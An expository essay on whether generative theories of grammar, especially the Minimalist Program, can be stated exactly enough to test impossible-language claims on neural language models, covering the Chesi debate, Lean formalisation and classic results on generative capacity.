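# Can the Minimalist Program and other generative theories of grammar be made exact enough to test on neural language models?

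## What is a possible human language, and why ask a neural network?

Generative grammar is a school of linguistics that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Its members describe a language by writing a generative grammar, a system of rules that assigns structures to all and only the sentences of that language. English has no longest sentence, so no finite list could include every sentence, but a finite set of rules can generate them all if the rules apply to their own output. Generative linguists also want to establish what human languages can and cannot be like. In recent years researchers have tried to test claims of that kind on neural language models, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

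### The grammar in the speaker's mind

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky called a grammar "generative" only if it is fully explicit, meaning that it does not rely on the reader's intelligence. A school grammar that gives a few examples of a construction and leaves the pupil to extend the pattern is not generative, however accurate the examples are.

The grammar describes a speaker's knowledge of a language. Linguists now call the grammar in a speaker's mind an I-language, to distinguish it from the sentences the speaker produces. For example, most people find the sentence "The man who the boy who Alice scolds knows left" incomprehensible. On Chomsky's account, the rules of English allow it, but it is hard to understand because nesting a clause inside another of the same kind strains memory. So a sentence can be grammatical even though speakers find it unacceptable and almost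 never write it.

Children acquire this knowledge in a few years from what people around them happen to say, and a baby will learn whichever language it grows up with. Chomsky argued in 1965 that a child must therefore start with a specification of the form that the grammar of a "possible human language" can take, and a way of choosing among grammars of that form to fit what the child hears. On the generative view, Universal Grammar is the inborn part of the ability to learn a language. A theory of Universal Grammar must allow for every language people speak or sign, yet be restrictive enough to explain why children settle on a grammar so quickly.

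An attested language is one that people are known to have spoken or signed natively. A possible language is one that a child could acquire in the normal way, whether or not anyone ever has, and an impossible language is one that no child could. A pattern found in no attested language is not necessarily impossible, since it may be missing by accident or because it is awkward to use.

Chomsky gave examples of what his theory at the time ruled out. A language might form questions by moving one category of word in front of another, as English does, but not by reversing the sentence, swapping the odd-numbered words with the even-numbered ones, or inserting a marker at the midpoint. He added that a person might well master such a system as a puzzle, using other mental abilities, which still complicates experiments. The theory predicts that people would go about learning it differently from a possible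 human language.

### Why no rule that counts words will do

The standard illustration is the English yes-or-no question. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), the linguist Tim Hunter explains it with the sentences below. Each question has the same words as its statement, with one "will" moved to the front.

| Statement | Question | Which "will" moves |
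|---|---|---|
| The dog will bark | Will the dog bark? | the third word |
| The dog in the corner will bark | Will the dog in the corner bark? | the sixth word |
| The dog that will chase the cat will bark | Will the dog that will chase the cat bark? | the eighth word, the last "will" |
| The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark | Will the dog in the corner chase the dog that will bark? | the sixth word, the first "will" |

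"Move the third word" works for the first row but fails on the second. "Move the first *will*" works for both but fails on the third row, where it yields "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" "Move the last *will*" works for the third row but fails on the fourth. No position in the string, counted from either end, picks the right word every time.

A rule stated over phrases picks the right "will" in every row. In the third sentence, "the dog that will chase the cat" is a single phrase, the subject, and the first "will" is inside it. The second "will" belongs to the main clause, and it is the one that moves. In a tree diagram of the sentence, it is exactly two steps below the top node, as is the "will" that moves in every other row. Linguists call this kind of rule structure-dependent.

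Hunter points out that rules that can be stated in terms of phrases but not by counting are found throughout the world's languages, while no known language has a rule that can be stated only by counting. Generative linguists explain this by saying that languages with counting rules are impossible. They mean that no child's development would ever produce such a language, rather than that one would arise and then die out because children learned it badly.

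### Merge, movement, phases and externalisation

The way generative linguists derive such facts has changed a good deal since 1965. The Minimalist Program, Chomsky's research programme since the early 1990s, tries to derive syntax from the fewest possible operations. One reason, according to Chomsky, Seely and colleagues in *Merge and the Strong Minimalist Thesis* (2023), is that language appeared recently in evolutionary terms, which left little time for an elaborate inborn system to evolve. They also keep the 1965 aim that the inborn system must allow all possible languages and rule out all impossible ones.

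The central operation is Merge, which combines two syntactic objects into one. For "Alice scolds Bill", Merge first forms the set {scolds, Bill} and then combines "Alice" with that set to give {Alice, {scolds, Bill}}. Merge can apply to what it has already built, so the structures have no size limit.

Merge can also combine an object it has built with a part of that object, which produces movement. Leaving "does" aside, the question "Who does Alice scold?" starts as {Alice, {scold, who}} and becomes {who, {Alice, {scold, who}}}. The structure now contains two copies of "who". Speakers pronounce only the higher one, and the silent lower one explains why hearers understand "who" as the person scolded.

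Even the plain statement involves movement in the current analysis. "Alice" starts out next to the verb phrase, where it receives its role as the scolder, and then moves up to the subject position, next to the element that carries tense. Movement is limited by phases. A phase is a unit of structure, such as a clause, whose inside is closed to later operations once the unit is complete. In "Alice scolds Bill", the verb phrase with its scolder forms one phase and the whole clause forms another. When the smaller phase is complete, the part containing "scolds" and "Bill" closes, but "Alice", at the edge, can still move. On the usual account, a question word that starts as the object must move to that edge before the phase closes if it is to reach the front of the sentence. Syntacticians have used phases to explain some islands, which are parts of a sentence that a phrase cannot move out of. The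 clause after "because" is an island, so "Who does Alice scold Bill because Carol likes?" is unacceptable.

The structures built so far have no word order, since {scolds, Bill} is the same set as {Bill, scolds}. Externalisation turns the unordered structure into a pronounceable string, and languages do this differently. English puts the verb before its object, whereas Japanese puts it after. Chomsky and his co-authors take the lack of order in syntax to explain structure dependence. If syntax works on sets, a rule that depends on word order, such as "move the third word", cannot be stated. They cite experiments in which children of thirty months already follow structure in "the boy and the girl are in the room", where agreement with the nearest noun, "girl", would require "is".

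But this explanation covers only what happens before externalisation. Afterwards the words have an order, and some rules depend on it. *Structures, Not Strings* (Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, 2015) discusses the contraction of "want to" to "wanna", which English speakers allow only when nothing, not even a silent copy, stands between the two words. A rule that placed a verb's ending four words after the verb would also depend on order. To exclude it, a theory has to specify what externalisation can and cannot do, and the definition of Merge does not specify this.

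### What a language model computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a network that takes a sequence of words and estimates which word comes next. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual kind, which is built on a design called the Transformer. Real models often work with pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here. The weights begin at random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the actual next words in a large body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. The network gets no explicit instruction about phrases, clauses or trees.

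Three measurements recur in the experiments, and all of them come from the probabilities the model assigns. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word in its context:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Alice" a probability of 1/64 as the first word, "scolds" 1/256 after "Alice", and "Bill" 1/16 after "Alice scolds". The surprisals are 6, 8 and 4 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. The average here is 6 bits, so the perplexity is 64, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 64 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and experimenters who train a model on a language usually report its perplexity on unseen sentences of that language.

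Perplexity averages over every word, so a rule that affects one word in twenty barely changes it. To test particular rules, experimenters prefer minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect that makes one acceptable and the other not, such as "Alice scolds Bill" and "Alice scold Bill". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and its score is the share of pairs it passes, where chance is 50 per cent. Some researchers compare only the surprisal of the critical word. The two sentences have to be nearly identical because probability depends on much besides grammar. For example, "Alice chides Bill" is grammatical but probably less likely than "Alice scolds Bill", because "chides" is a rarer word.

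Scores like these are evidence about a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. The first two rows of the table above fit both "move the first *will*" and "move the *will* of the main clause". If a learner has met only sentences like those, its response to the third row shows its bias.

Networks are attractive here partly because nobody may raise a child on an invented language to see whether the child learns it. Researchers have tried invented languages on adults, and *Merge and the Strong Minimalist Thesis* reports brain-imaging work in which the language areas responded normally to languages modelled on real ones, while other invented languages produced activity typical of puzzle-solving. But adults already have a first language. Isabel Papadimitriou, a computational linguist, told Quanta Magazine (*Can AI Models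 Show Us How People Learn?*, 2025) that "there's no animal model of language" either, and that language models are the first thing researchers can intervene on in this way.

Experimenters usually make a perturbed language by applying a fixed change to the sentences of a real one. They train one copy of a network on English and another on the altered English, then compare the two. For instance, Chomsky's rule of swapping odd and even words turns "Alice scolds Bill" into "scolds Alice Bill". This is also the ordinary word order of a verb-first language such as Welsh, and only longer sentences show that the rule depends on counting words. To tell whether a language is impossible, one therefore has to know its rule, because a few strings are never enough.

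### The claim that set off the experiments

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They argued that humans have a Universal Grammar that limits the languages they can learn, while these programs by design have no limit on what they can learn, or rather memorise. On this view, a program that can learn any language does not explain why human languages are as they are. Its fluency is not evidence about human language, and more data would not help.

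The essay offered little evidence for such a broad claim. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out that the essay's crucial words linked to their own 2020 experiment, which used an older type of network. They still defend the conclusion against the larger experiments that followed. In the same year as the essay, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued instead that the success of language models refutes Chomsky's whole approach to language.

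Two questions must be settled before either side can win this argument, and the first is whether the theory is exact enough to yield predictions. In 1965 Chomsky could name forbidden operations because he had said what kind of operation a grammar may contain. A theory built on Merge forbids a given language only in combination with its other principles and some account of externalisation, so nobody can work out what the theory excludes until all of these are stated.

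Testing these predictions on a network requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a theory's claims to a quantity measured in an experiment. The theory is about what a child can acquire, while the experiment measures surprisal or perplexity. The linking hypothesis would have to be something like "what a child cannot acquire, a network will learn more slowly", and neither the grammar nor the network provides a reason to believe that.

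## How explicit must a grammar theory be before it can be tested?

Linguists use the word "theory" for several things, which need not all be equally exact. The Minimalist Program is a research programme, consisting of an aim and some ideas about how to achieve it. Linguists cannot derive sentences from an aim, so no experiment could refute the programme, though they might give it up if it stopped leading them to good theories.

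A theory within the programme is more definite than the programme itself. It has to state the operations, the limits on them, and the steps that turn a structure into a string of words. Linguists have proposed many conflicting Minimalist theories. A grammar of one language consists of a theory plus that language's words, the properties that decide what each word combines with, and the choices that vary between languages, such as whether the verb comes before its object.

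The Minimalist Program need not be exact for a test to work. Testing whether a theory correctly excludes "Alice scold Bill" requires a grammar of English written in that theory, because the theory alone contains no English words from which to derive a sentence. Testing whether a theory rules out an impossible language requires the theory to be exact enough to determine what all its grammars can generate, because the claim is that none of them would generate that language. Haspelmath (2025) uses different terms, calling the description of one language a theory and the general apparatus a framework, and says that mixing up the two has often caused confusion.

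### Pullum's boojum

The complaint that generative linguists are not exact enough is much older than language models. In his 1989 polemic "Formal linguistics meets the boojum", the linguist Geoffrey Pullum argued that formal linguistics had vanished. In his view, leading syntacticians still described their work as formal but no longer stated their principles precisely enough for a reader to work out the consequences.

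Chomsky argued in 1990 that formalisation is a tool, worth using when it helps research. Mathematicians had worked without formalisation in the modern sense until about a century earlier, and molecular biologists still did. He saw no reason to think that linguistics was so much more advanced than these fields that it needed more formalisation.

But a claim that something is impossible requires an exact theory, as the history of mathematics shows. Geometers worked informally for centuries, showing that a ruler-and-compass construction exists by carrying it out. To prove that no such construction trisects every angle, they first needed an exact definition of a construction. Similarly, a linguist can analyze a few sentences informally, but needs an exact definition of a possible grammar to claim that a language is impossible.

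### Chesi's case

In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), Cristiano Chesi, who works on Minimalism, accepted Piantadosi's attack on Chomsky's approach as partly deserved. The *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published the article with replies from other linguists.

Chesi begins with a round table he helped organise in Pavia in November 2013. It was called "Can there be a Hilbert List of Syntax (yet)?", after the list of open problems that David Hilbert gave mathematicians in 1900. Prominent syntacticians gave sixteen talks over two days, then tried to draw up a common agenda but could not state the problems within one framework. Nearly every problem came with a proposed solution whose assumptions usually clashed with the premises of the others. Chesi blames Minimalism, which he says had turned into a set of "Personal Minimalisms".

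He works through one clash between assumptions in detail. Most English speakers accept "I saw a very good picture yesterday of the museum", but "I saw the best picture yesterday of the museum" sounds much worse. On the standard Minimalist model, syntax feeds two separate components, one for pronunciation and one for meaning, which have no other contact. Some linguists place an optional, silent movement of phrases such as "a very good picture" in the meaning component. But a successful analysis of the two sentences makes the position of "of the museum", which is a matter of pronunciation, depend on that silent movement. These assumptions cannot all be true, but nobody has to say which one is wrong as long as they appear in separate papers.

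Chesi wants to replace impressions of a theory's merit with definitions. His "Language Problem" is whether a theory can generate and recognise all and only the sentences of a given language. For Chomsky, descriptive adequacy meant getting the native speaker's intuitions right. Chesi makes it measurable by defining the better of two theories as the one that captures more sentences with fewer instructions. He measures computational efficiency in steps, so the most efficient derivation reaches the intended structure in the fewest. Deriving "Alice scolds Bill" takes three steps (select the words, then apply Merge twice), and the instructions for it take up less than 300 bytes in Python.

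He draws two requirements from these definitions. The theory must be fully formal, because a computer program has no human reader to fill in its gaps. Linguists must also agree on a shared test set, since the sizes of theories can be compared only if the theories cover the same data. He points to collections that computational linguists already use, such as SyntaxGym, whose 39 groups of tests contain about 4,000 sentences. A typical pair is "The author that the senators hurt is good" and the same sentence with "are" in place of "is".

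Even if a theory met both demands, the claim about impossible languages would remain untested. A theory that allowed a grammar for every conceivable language would include a correct grammar of English and of every other attested language, but it would rule out nothing. Testing a grammar of English on English sentences can show whether that grammar is right, but finding out what the theory forbids requires examining the whole range of grammars it permits.

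### Merge without limits

Chesi's main example of an unfinished idea is Merge itself. The previous section derived "Alice scolds Bill" by combining "scolds" with "Bill" first. Nothing in the definition of Merge requires that order. One can equally well start with the two names:

1. Merge(Alice, Bill) = {Alice, Bill}
2. Merge(scolds, {Alice, Bill}) = {scolds, {Alice, Bill}}

This structure makes "Alice Bill" a phrase, which no test for phrases supports. For instance, no single question word can replace the pair. If each set can be ordered either way, the structure also allows only "scolds Alice Bill", "scolds Bill Alice", "Alice Bill scolds" and "Bill Alice scolds", none of which is a basic English sentence. It cannot put the verb in the middle, as English does.

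Three words can form only three structures, one of them bad, but ten words can form more than 34 million even without movement, and almost all of these are useless. Chesi calls an operation that regularly produces such surplus "computationally speaking, useless". If a later filter removes the bad structures, the filter adds instructions and the discarded structures add steps, so the theory does worse on both of his measures. He prefers to restrict Merge from the start. Edward Stabler's Minimalist Grammars of 1997 do this by giving words features that determine what they can combine with.

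By contrast, Chomsky and his collaborators currently use a model in which Merge builds structures freely and three kinds of filter are then applied. *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* (2025) describes this model, in which some of the filters depend on the particular language.

Stabler rejects Chesi's argument, although Chesi holds up Stabler's formalism as the example to follow. In *Rejecting a pessimistic assessment and instrumentalist prescription for linguistic theory*, Stabler (2025) replies that simple parts which produce too much on their own are normal in computing. A sorted list, for example, is a rearrangement of the original list that is in order. A list can have a huge number of rearrangements, and the requirement of order picks out the one wanted. It makes sense to define the two conditions separately, but no sensible sorting program writes out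 every rearrangement and then looks for the right one. Stabler says linguists can likewise define structures by a series of general operations, then combine these mathematically into one operation that gives the same result in a single pass.

This seems a good answer to the charge of inefficiency, because the 34 million structures use no resources if no device ever builds them.

It is less helpful to someone who wants to test the theory. Linguists can only combine operations they have defined, so a theory of free Merge plus filters is only as exact as its least precisely defined filter.

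### What a programmer has to decide

Jason Ginsburg has spent years writing computer programs that carry out Minimalist derivations. In *Large Language Models and Minimalism* (2025), he describes implementing Chomsky's recent proposals in a program that derives simple statements and several kinds of question. To make the program run, he had to take positions on matters that syntacticians still dispute.

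| Question | Positions in the literature | What Ginsburg did |
|---|---|---|
| Feature inheritance: does the element that carries tense get its features from the element that opens the clause, such as "that"? | Much recent work assumes that it does | Left it out, as complex and short of strong evidence |
| Head movement: how does a single word such as "will" move, and at what stage? | In the syntax, by one of several mechanisms; after the syntax; or some of each | Placed it after the syntax, following Chomsky's latest papers |
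| FormCopy: how do two noun phrases come to refer to the same person? | Chomsky proposed the FormCopy relation in 2021, and many syntacticians do not accept it or do not know it | Adopted it |

Whether head movement happens in the syntax or after it affects the best-known argument in the field. In "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?", the word that moves is a head. If "will" moves after the syntax, the lack of word order in syntax no longer explains by itself why the rule follows structure. The theory must also state that the later stage works on structure too, or that it moves "will" before the words have an order. Two Minimalists can therefore disagree about why, and perhaps whether, a counting rule is impossible.

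Ginsburg agrees with Chesi that no single Minimalist theory covers all the constructions in SyntaxGym. He adds that Minimalists can probably account for each of them separately, which is unsurprising because SyntaxGym's designers took the phenomena from an introductory syntax textbook. He attributes the lack of an agreed theory to how little linguists yet understand. An experimental result that contradicts Ginsburg's program would therefore count against his combination of choices, any of which another Minimalist could reject.

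### Does the field need one formal theory?

Several of the replies question whether it is reasonable to ask for agreement on a single formalism. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in *No*, accept that generative linguistics has no unified formalism, but answer that hardly any science of complex phenomena has one. They also object that Chesi condemns a whole field for the faults of one part of it. Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, makes the related point that Lexical Functional Grammar and Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, two rivals of Minimalism, have a long history of tight formalisation. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, attributes the crisis much more to generativists' limited social ambitions than to a lack of rigour.

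Stabler thinks that Chesi was wrong to look for consensus on foundations. In any science, he says, researchers agree mostly on generalisations of middling scope and continue to dispute the foundations. Leading physicists disagree about string theory, for example, and leading biologists about group selection. One of his examples of a generalisation of middling scope is the "final-over-final condition", which roughly forbids orders such as verb, object, auxiliary. Linguists can discuss quite clearly which small words seem to break it, even though, as far as he knows, nobody has built it into a larger formal theory.

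His example suggests a simpler test. An experimenter could train one network on a language that obeys the condition and another on a language that breaks it, without any theory of Merge. The condition would have to be stated exactly, but one sentence is enough. The experiment could not support or undermine Minimalism unless somebody had first derived the condition from a Minimalist theory.

### Measuring a theory by its length

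Chesi's idea that the better theory captures more with less has a mathematical form called minimum description length. One adds up the bits needed to write down the grammar, G, and the bits needed to write down a body of data, D, with the grammar's help:

$$\text{total length} = L(G) + L(D \mid G)$$

The grammar with the smallest total is preferred. A grammar that lists every sentence has a large first term, while one that allows anything has a large second term because it does not help predict which sentences occur.

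Chomsky has denied that size is what matters, and his example is a pair of tiny grammars for a phrase X:

- G1: X → Y W B, X → Y W
- G2: X → B W Y, X → Y W

In "read the book in the library", Y is "read", W is "the book" and B is "in the library". The two grammars contain the same number of rules and symbols, but only G1 captures that B is optional. In his closing answer to the replies, *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling*, Chesi (2025) points out that both rules of G1 begin with Y W, so they can be shortened to a single rule, X → Y W (B). G2 can't be shortened this way, so G1 is smaller after compression, which is the result Chomsky wanted.

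However, the shortening works only in a notation that has brackets for optional items. Stabler raises this as a general problem, because a theory's length depends on the notation and so cannot decide between theories of similar length.

The computational linguist Thomas Graf raises a further objection in *The dose makes the poison* (2025), based on work by Marina Ermolaeva. He reports that in 2023 Ermolaeva wrote several Minimalist analyses as Minimalist Grammars and measured both terms of the sum. She found that very small sets of data can favour grammars that merely fit those data, because stating a real generalisation adds more to the first term than it removes from the second. With a very large and varied corpus, the second term almost entirely determines which grammar is favoured.

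The length of a grammar matters less to the comparison as the number of sentences grows. Suppose grammar A takes 1,000 bits to write down and grammar B takes 1,500, while an average sentence takes 20 bits to encode with A and 19.9 with B. For 1,000 sentences, the total for A is 400 bits shorter. For 100,000 sentences, the total for B is 9,500 bits shorter, and either grammar makes up less than 0.1% of its total. The total then barely reflects the simplicity of the grammar, which is what syntacticians wanted to measure.

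Graf is equally wary of shared test sets. A score shows how often a system answers correctly, but not whether it does so for the right reasons. He cites a language model whose good results on a reasoning test fell to chance once researchers added examples that negated part of the originals. Speakers' judgements also depend on how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is, so a theory could score well by tracking those factors while getting the syntax wrong. He also fears that a poor theory with many supporters would beat a good one with few, because more people would be adjusting it to the test. He does not reject all measurement, and researchers in his own approach, subregular syntax, compare analyses by how much memory they require.

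In his closing answer, Chesi concedes that his criticism applies to Minimalism, that other frameworks are in a stronger position, and that linguists need not formalise every intuition from the start. He also agrees that a bigger corpus would not help. His "Hilbert's list for syntax" is now a small, shared list of contrasts, each chosen because two theories make different predictions about it. Graf had objected that such a list could go on for ever, and Chesi replies that it would do so only if there were infinitely many theories to separate.

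He still requires consistency. If one fragment of theory explains one generalisation, another explains a second, and the two fragments contradict each other, linguists should look for a third that explains both generalisations. Stabler shares Chesi's interest in formalising small fragments, but he has never felt that he would learn more from a large one.

### Proof checkers and AI assistants

Much of this argument assumed that formalisation is slow and few people can do it. Ginsburg notes that most syntacticians do not program and most programmers know little syntax. In 2026 the work became much easier, because AI systems can now write definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

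Linglib (2026) is a Lean library that Robert Hawkins introduced in February so that linguists would not have to rebuild the same definitions for each paper. It stores general theories, the word lists of particular languages, and recorded facts such as speakers' judgements separately, and connects them with theorems. If someone changes a definition, Lean flags every theorem that no longer follows, so a clash like the one over "a very good picture" would show up when someone tried to combine the two analyses. The library includes a version of Minimalism as well as rival frameworks. It can also hold competing accounts of the same phenomena, and Hawkins (2026) used it to compare nine theories of tense on 22 phenomena.

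In *Co-Linguistics*, Chemla, Spector and colleagues (September 2026) reported using AI models to help with theories of meaning. One case concerned presuppositions, which are what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Alice stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke. Linguists had compared five theories of how presuppositions behave in longer sentences and worked out by hand which were equivalent. Anthropic's model Claude checked and corrected those results and proposed new ones. In another case, OpenAI's Codex helped revise Spector's theory of pronouns, which had wrongly ruled out "Either it is upstairs, or there isn't a bathroom". The revised theory covers such sentences and seems no more complex than the original.

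Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions express what the linguist meant. Chemla and colleagues insist that linguists remain responsible for checking this. They also note that a theory's length depends on whether it is written in Lean or Python, so Stabler's objection to measuring theories by length still stands.

A proof checker cannot choose among Ginsburg's options for head movement either. With an AI assistant, a linguist could now formalise three versions, with head movement in the syntax, after it, or in both places, and then prove which languages each version rules out. That would turn a vague disagreement into a list of differing predictions. Someone would still have to decide which versions Minimalists are prepared to defend, and an experiment on a network would test only the version the experimenter picked.

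## Which generative theories have exact versions?

Several generative theories had exact versions long before AI assistants could write them. People can prove what an exact theory's grammars generate, and some of the proofs surprised the linguists who used the theory. These proofs showed that the transformational grammar of the 1960s excluded almost nothing, and that one version of its successor excluded more than its supporters had noticed.

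### The Chomsky hierarchy

For these proofs, a language is any set of strings. In the 1950s Chomsky ranked such sets by the kind of rule that can generate them, and linguists call the ranking the Chomsky hierarchy. Each class in the table contains the classes above it. The computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed the class in the middle row in 1985.

| Class | Example | Memory a machine needs to recognise it |
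|---|---|---|
| Regular | "old", "very old", "very very old" and so on | A fixed amount, however long the string |
| Context-free | Nested brackets, which close in the reverse of the order they opened: ( [ ] ) | A stack, where only the latest item is within reach |
| Mildly context-sensitive | Crossing brackets, which close in the order they opened: ( [ ) ] | Roughly, a stack of stacks |
| Context-sensitive | Strings of exactly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … words | Space in proportion to the string |
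| Recursively enumerable | Computer programs that eventually stop | No limit |

English has nested dependencies. In "The man who the boy who Alice scolds knows left", "Alice" goes with "scolds", "boy" with "knows" and "man" with "left". The grammar sets no limit on such nesting, so English is not a regular language.

A language is recursively enumerable if some program, given unlimited time, would list exactly the strings in it. If a string is not in the language, the program may run for ever without showing that.

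The weak generative capacity of a formalism is the set of string languages it can describe. Its strong generative capacity also covers the structures it assigns to the strings. Two grammars that both generate only "Alice scolds Bill" are weakly equivalent even if one groups "scolds" with "Bill" and the other groups "Alice" with "scolds".

### A theory that excluded almost nothing

In the theory of *Aspects*, phrase-structure rules built a "deep structure", and transformations then moved, copied and deleted parts of it to produce the sentence. Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved in 1973 that such grammars can generate every recursively enumerable language.

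Stirk (1990), in *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie*, reworked the proof for linguists. The grammar encodes a whole calculation in material that it later deletes. The deep structure consists of clauses nested inside one another, each containing a guess at one step of the calculation. The transformations start with the innermost clause and work outwards. They compute the next step, check that the next clause out contains it, and delete the duplicate. If every guess is right, only the result remains, which is the sentence. If a guess is wrong, a leftover symbol disqualifies the string.

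Linguists had already tried to restrict deletion by allowing a transformation to delete only material identical to something that remained, or items from a fixed list. Stirk's grammar obeys this restriction, and its phrase-structure rules are regular, the weakest kind.

Chomsky's 1965 list of forbidden operations ruled out any transformation that reverses a sentence. But if a program can list the sentences of English, another can list them backwards, and transformational grammars can generate any set of strings that a program can list. Some transformational grammar therefore generates exactly the reversed sentences of English, though indirectly. The limits on operations put almost no limit on which sets of strings the grammars could generate.

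Peters found a remedy in the same year. If every clause of the deep structure must leave at least one word in the sentence, a sentence of a given length can come from only a limited number of clauses, so a program can check all the possibilities. The grammars linguists actually proposed already met this condition, with harmless exceptions, but according to Stirk almost everyone ignored the result. The usual reply was that only structures matter, not strings, as in Geoffrey Sampson's 1973 paper "The Irrelevance of Transformational Omnipotence". Stirk objects that a limit on strings does matter, because it also limits the rules a linguist may write. Still, Peters's condition guarantees only that a program can decide whether a string is a sentence, and programs can do this for a vast number of languages unlike any human one.

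By the 1980s the theory had changed. Berwick (1984), in *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity, and Modern Linguistic Theories*, explains the difference with the sentence "Their sitting down promises to steady the canoe". In the old analysis, the deep structure contains "their sitting down" twice, as the subject of "promises" and as the subject of "steady", and a transformation deletes the second copy. This sentence can become the subject of a larger one, "Their sitting down promising to steady the canoe threatens to spoil the joke". The deep structure then contains the whole new subject twice, and each copy contains "their sitting down" twice, so the number of clauses at least doubles at every step.

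Government and Binding theory, which Chomsky developed in the 1980s before the Minimalist Program, has a single silent pronoun where the older theory had a copy, so each step adds one element. The Peters and Ritchie proof therefore doesn't apply to it, but this alone doesn't establish what Government and Binding can generate.

### Government and Binding in logic

In *On Descriptive Complexity, Language Complexity, and GB*, James Rogers found a way to answer that question for one version of the theory. He used a logic that can refer to the points of a tree, to sets of points, and to whether one point is above or to the left of another. Apart from some relabelling, the sets of trees that can be defined in this logic are exactly those that context-free grammars generate. Writing a theory's principles in this logic therefore proves that the theory is context-free.

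Rogers's logic could not express one common device. Linguists assigned numbers to noun phrases at random, to mark which ones refer to the same person and which gap a moved phrase came from, and then threw out the bad numberings. Rogers proved that if the numbering is unlimited, no program can always determine whether a set of principles allows any structure at all. He replaced the numbers with a principle from the syntactician Luigi Rizzi, roughly that a gap belongs to the nearest suitable phrase above it. With that change, he could state a nearly complete account of English in the logic, and the account is therefore context-free.

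His 1998 book gives the full treatment. Reviewing it, Miller and Pullum (2001) note that supporters of Government and Binding had criticised a rival, Generalised Phrase Structure Grammar, for being context-free and so unable to capture the facts. The Government and Binding account of English turned out to have the same limit.

The result holds for that account but not for Universal Grammar. It depends on movements of the same type never overlapping, which is true of English, but Rogers says that they do overlap in the usual analyses of Dutch. Miller and Pullum say that movement by copying, which Minimalism uses, cannot be stated in the logic either.

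### Shieber's Swiss German argument

Dutch subordinate clauses put the nouns first and the verbs after them in the same order, so the dependencies cross. But Dutch nouns do not show which verb they belong to. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) point out in *Parsing Beyond CFG* that the strings are roughly some number of nouns followed by the same number of verbs, and that a context-free grammar can generate them by wrongly pairing the first noun with the last verb, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. The Dutch evidence against context-free grammars therefore depends on the structures assigned to the sentences, and a linguist could reject it by proposing different ones.

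*Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (Shieber, 1985) uses examples from Swiss German, which marks nouns for case. "We helped Hans paint the house" is "mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche", word for word "we Hans the house helped paint". The verb for "help" requires the dative "em Hans", while the verbs for "let" and "paint" require the accusative. Speakers reject the sentence if a noun has the wrong case, so the crossing dependencies between nouns and verbs can be seen from the strings alone.

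The proof goes as follows:

1. Keep only the sentences that fit one fixed pattern: "Jan says that we", then any number of "d'chind" (the children, accusative), any number of "em Hans", a fixed middle, any number of "laa" (let), any number of "hälfe" (help), and "aastriiche" (paint).
2. Because the cases must match, the remaining sentences have as many "laa" as "d'chind" and as many "hälfe" as "em Hans". Writing one letter for each word gives $a^m b^n c^m d^n$.
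3. The pattern in step 1 is regular, and a context-free language stays context-free if one keeps only the strings that fit a regular pattern.
4. No context-free grammar generates $a^m b^n c^m d^n$, so Swiss German is not context-free.

Swiss German allows other word orders, but step 1 removes them from consideration. Earlier arguments failed at this point because part of a language can be complicated even when the whole is simple. For example, the set of all strings of English words is regular, although English, a subset of it, is not.

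Shieber interviewed four speakers separately about 62 clauses, and they agreed on the vast majority, though he admits that this was not a controlled experiment. He is firmer in rejecting the objection that the language is context-free because nobody embeds clauses more than a few levels deep. The same reasoning, he argues, would make every human language a finite list. Linglib, the Lean library described earlier, now contains a version of the argument that the language is not context-free. Lean has checked the proof that a pattern of this type is not context-free, but the library states the textbook theorem in step 3 without proving it.

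### The formalisms that converged

Joshi proposed tree-adjoining grammars, which are slightly more powerful than context-free grammars, since those may be too weak. A tree-adjoining grammar consists of a finite set of small trees and exact operations for combining them. Its distinctive operation splits a tree at an inner point and inserts another tree there. For example, inserting "does Carol think" into the tree for "who Alice scolds" gives "Who does Carol think Alice scolds?" A tree-adjoining grammar can generate the language made up of every string followed by one copy of itself, but not the language with two copies.

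In combinatory categorial grammar, each word has a category that determines what it combines with, and a few fixed rules do the combining. "Scolds", for example, needs a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left. Mark Steedman, who developed the theory, used it to predict the possible word orders of phrases such as "these five young boys". If "these" applies to the result of "five", "five" to the result of "young", and "young" to "boys", the rules allow 22 of the 24 possible orders. They forbid "five boys these young" and "young these boys five" because they combine only neighbours, and no two neighbouring words in those orders can combine.

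These formalisms look different, but they generate the same string languages, provided each categorial grammar may restrict its combining rules. This result appears in Joshi, Vijay-Shanker and Weir (1991), *The Convergence of Mildly Context-Sensitive Grammar Formalisms*, and also covers linear indexed grammars and head grammars. People had developed all four formalisms independently, and Kanazawa (2009), in *The Convergence of Well-Nested Mildly Context-Sensitive Grammar Formalisms*, takes the agreement as a sign that this class of languages is important. The agreement suggests that the class is mathematically natural, but whether human languages belong to it is an empirical question.

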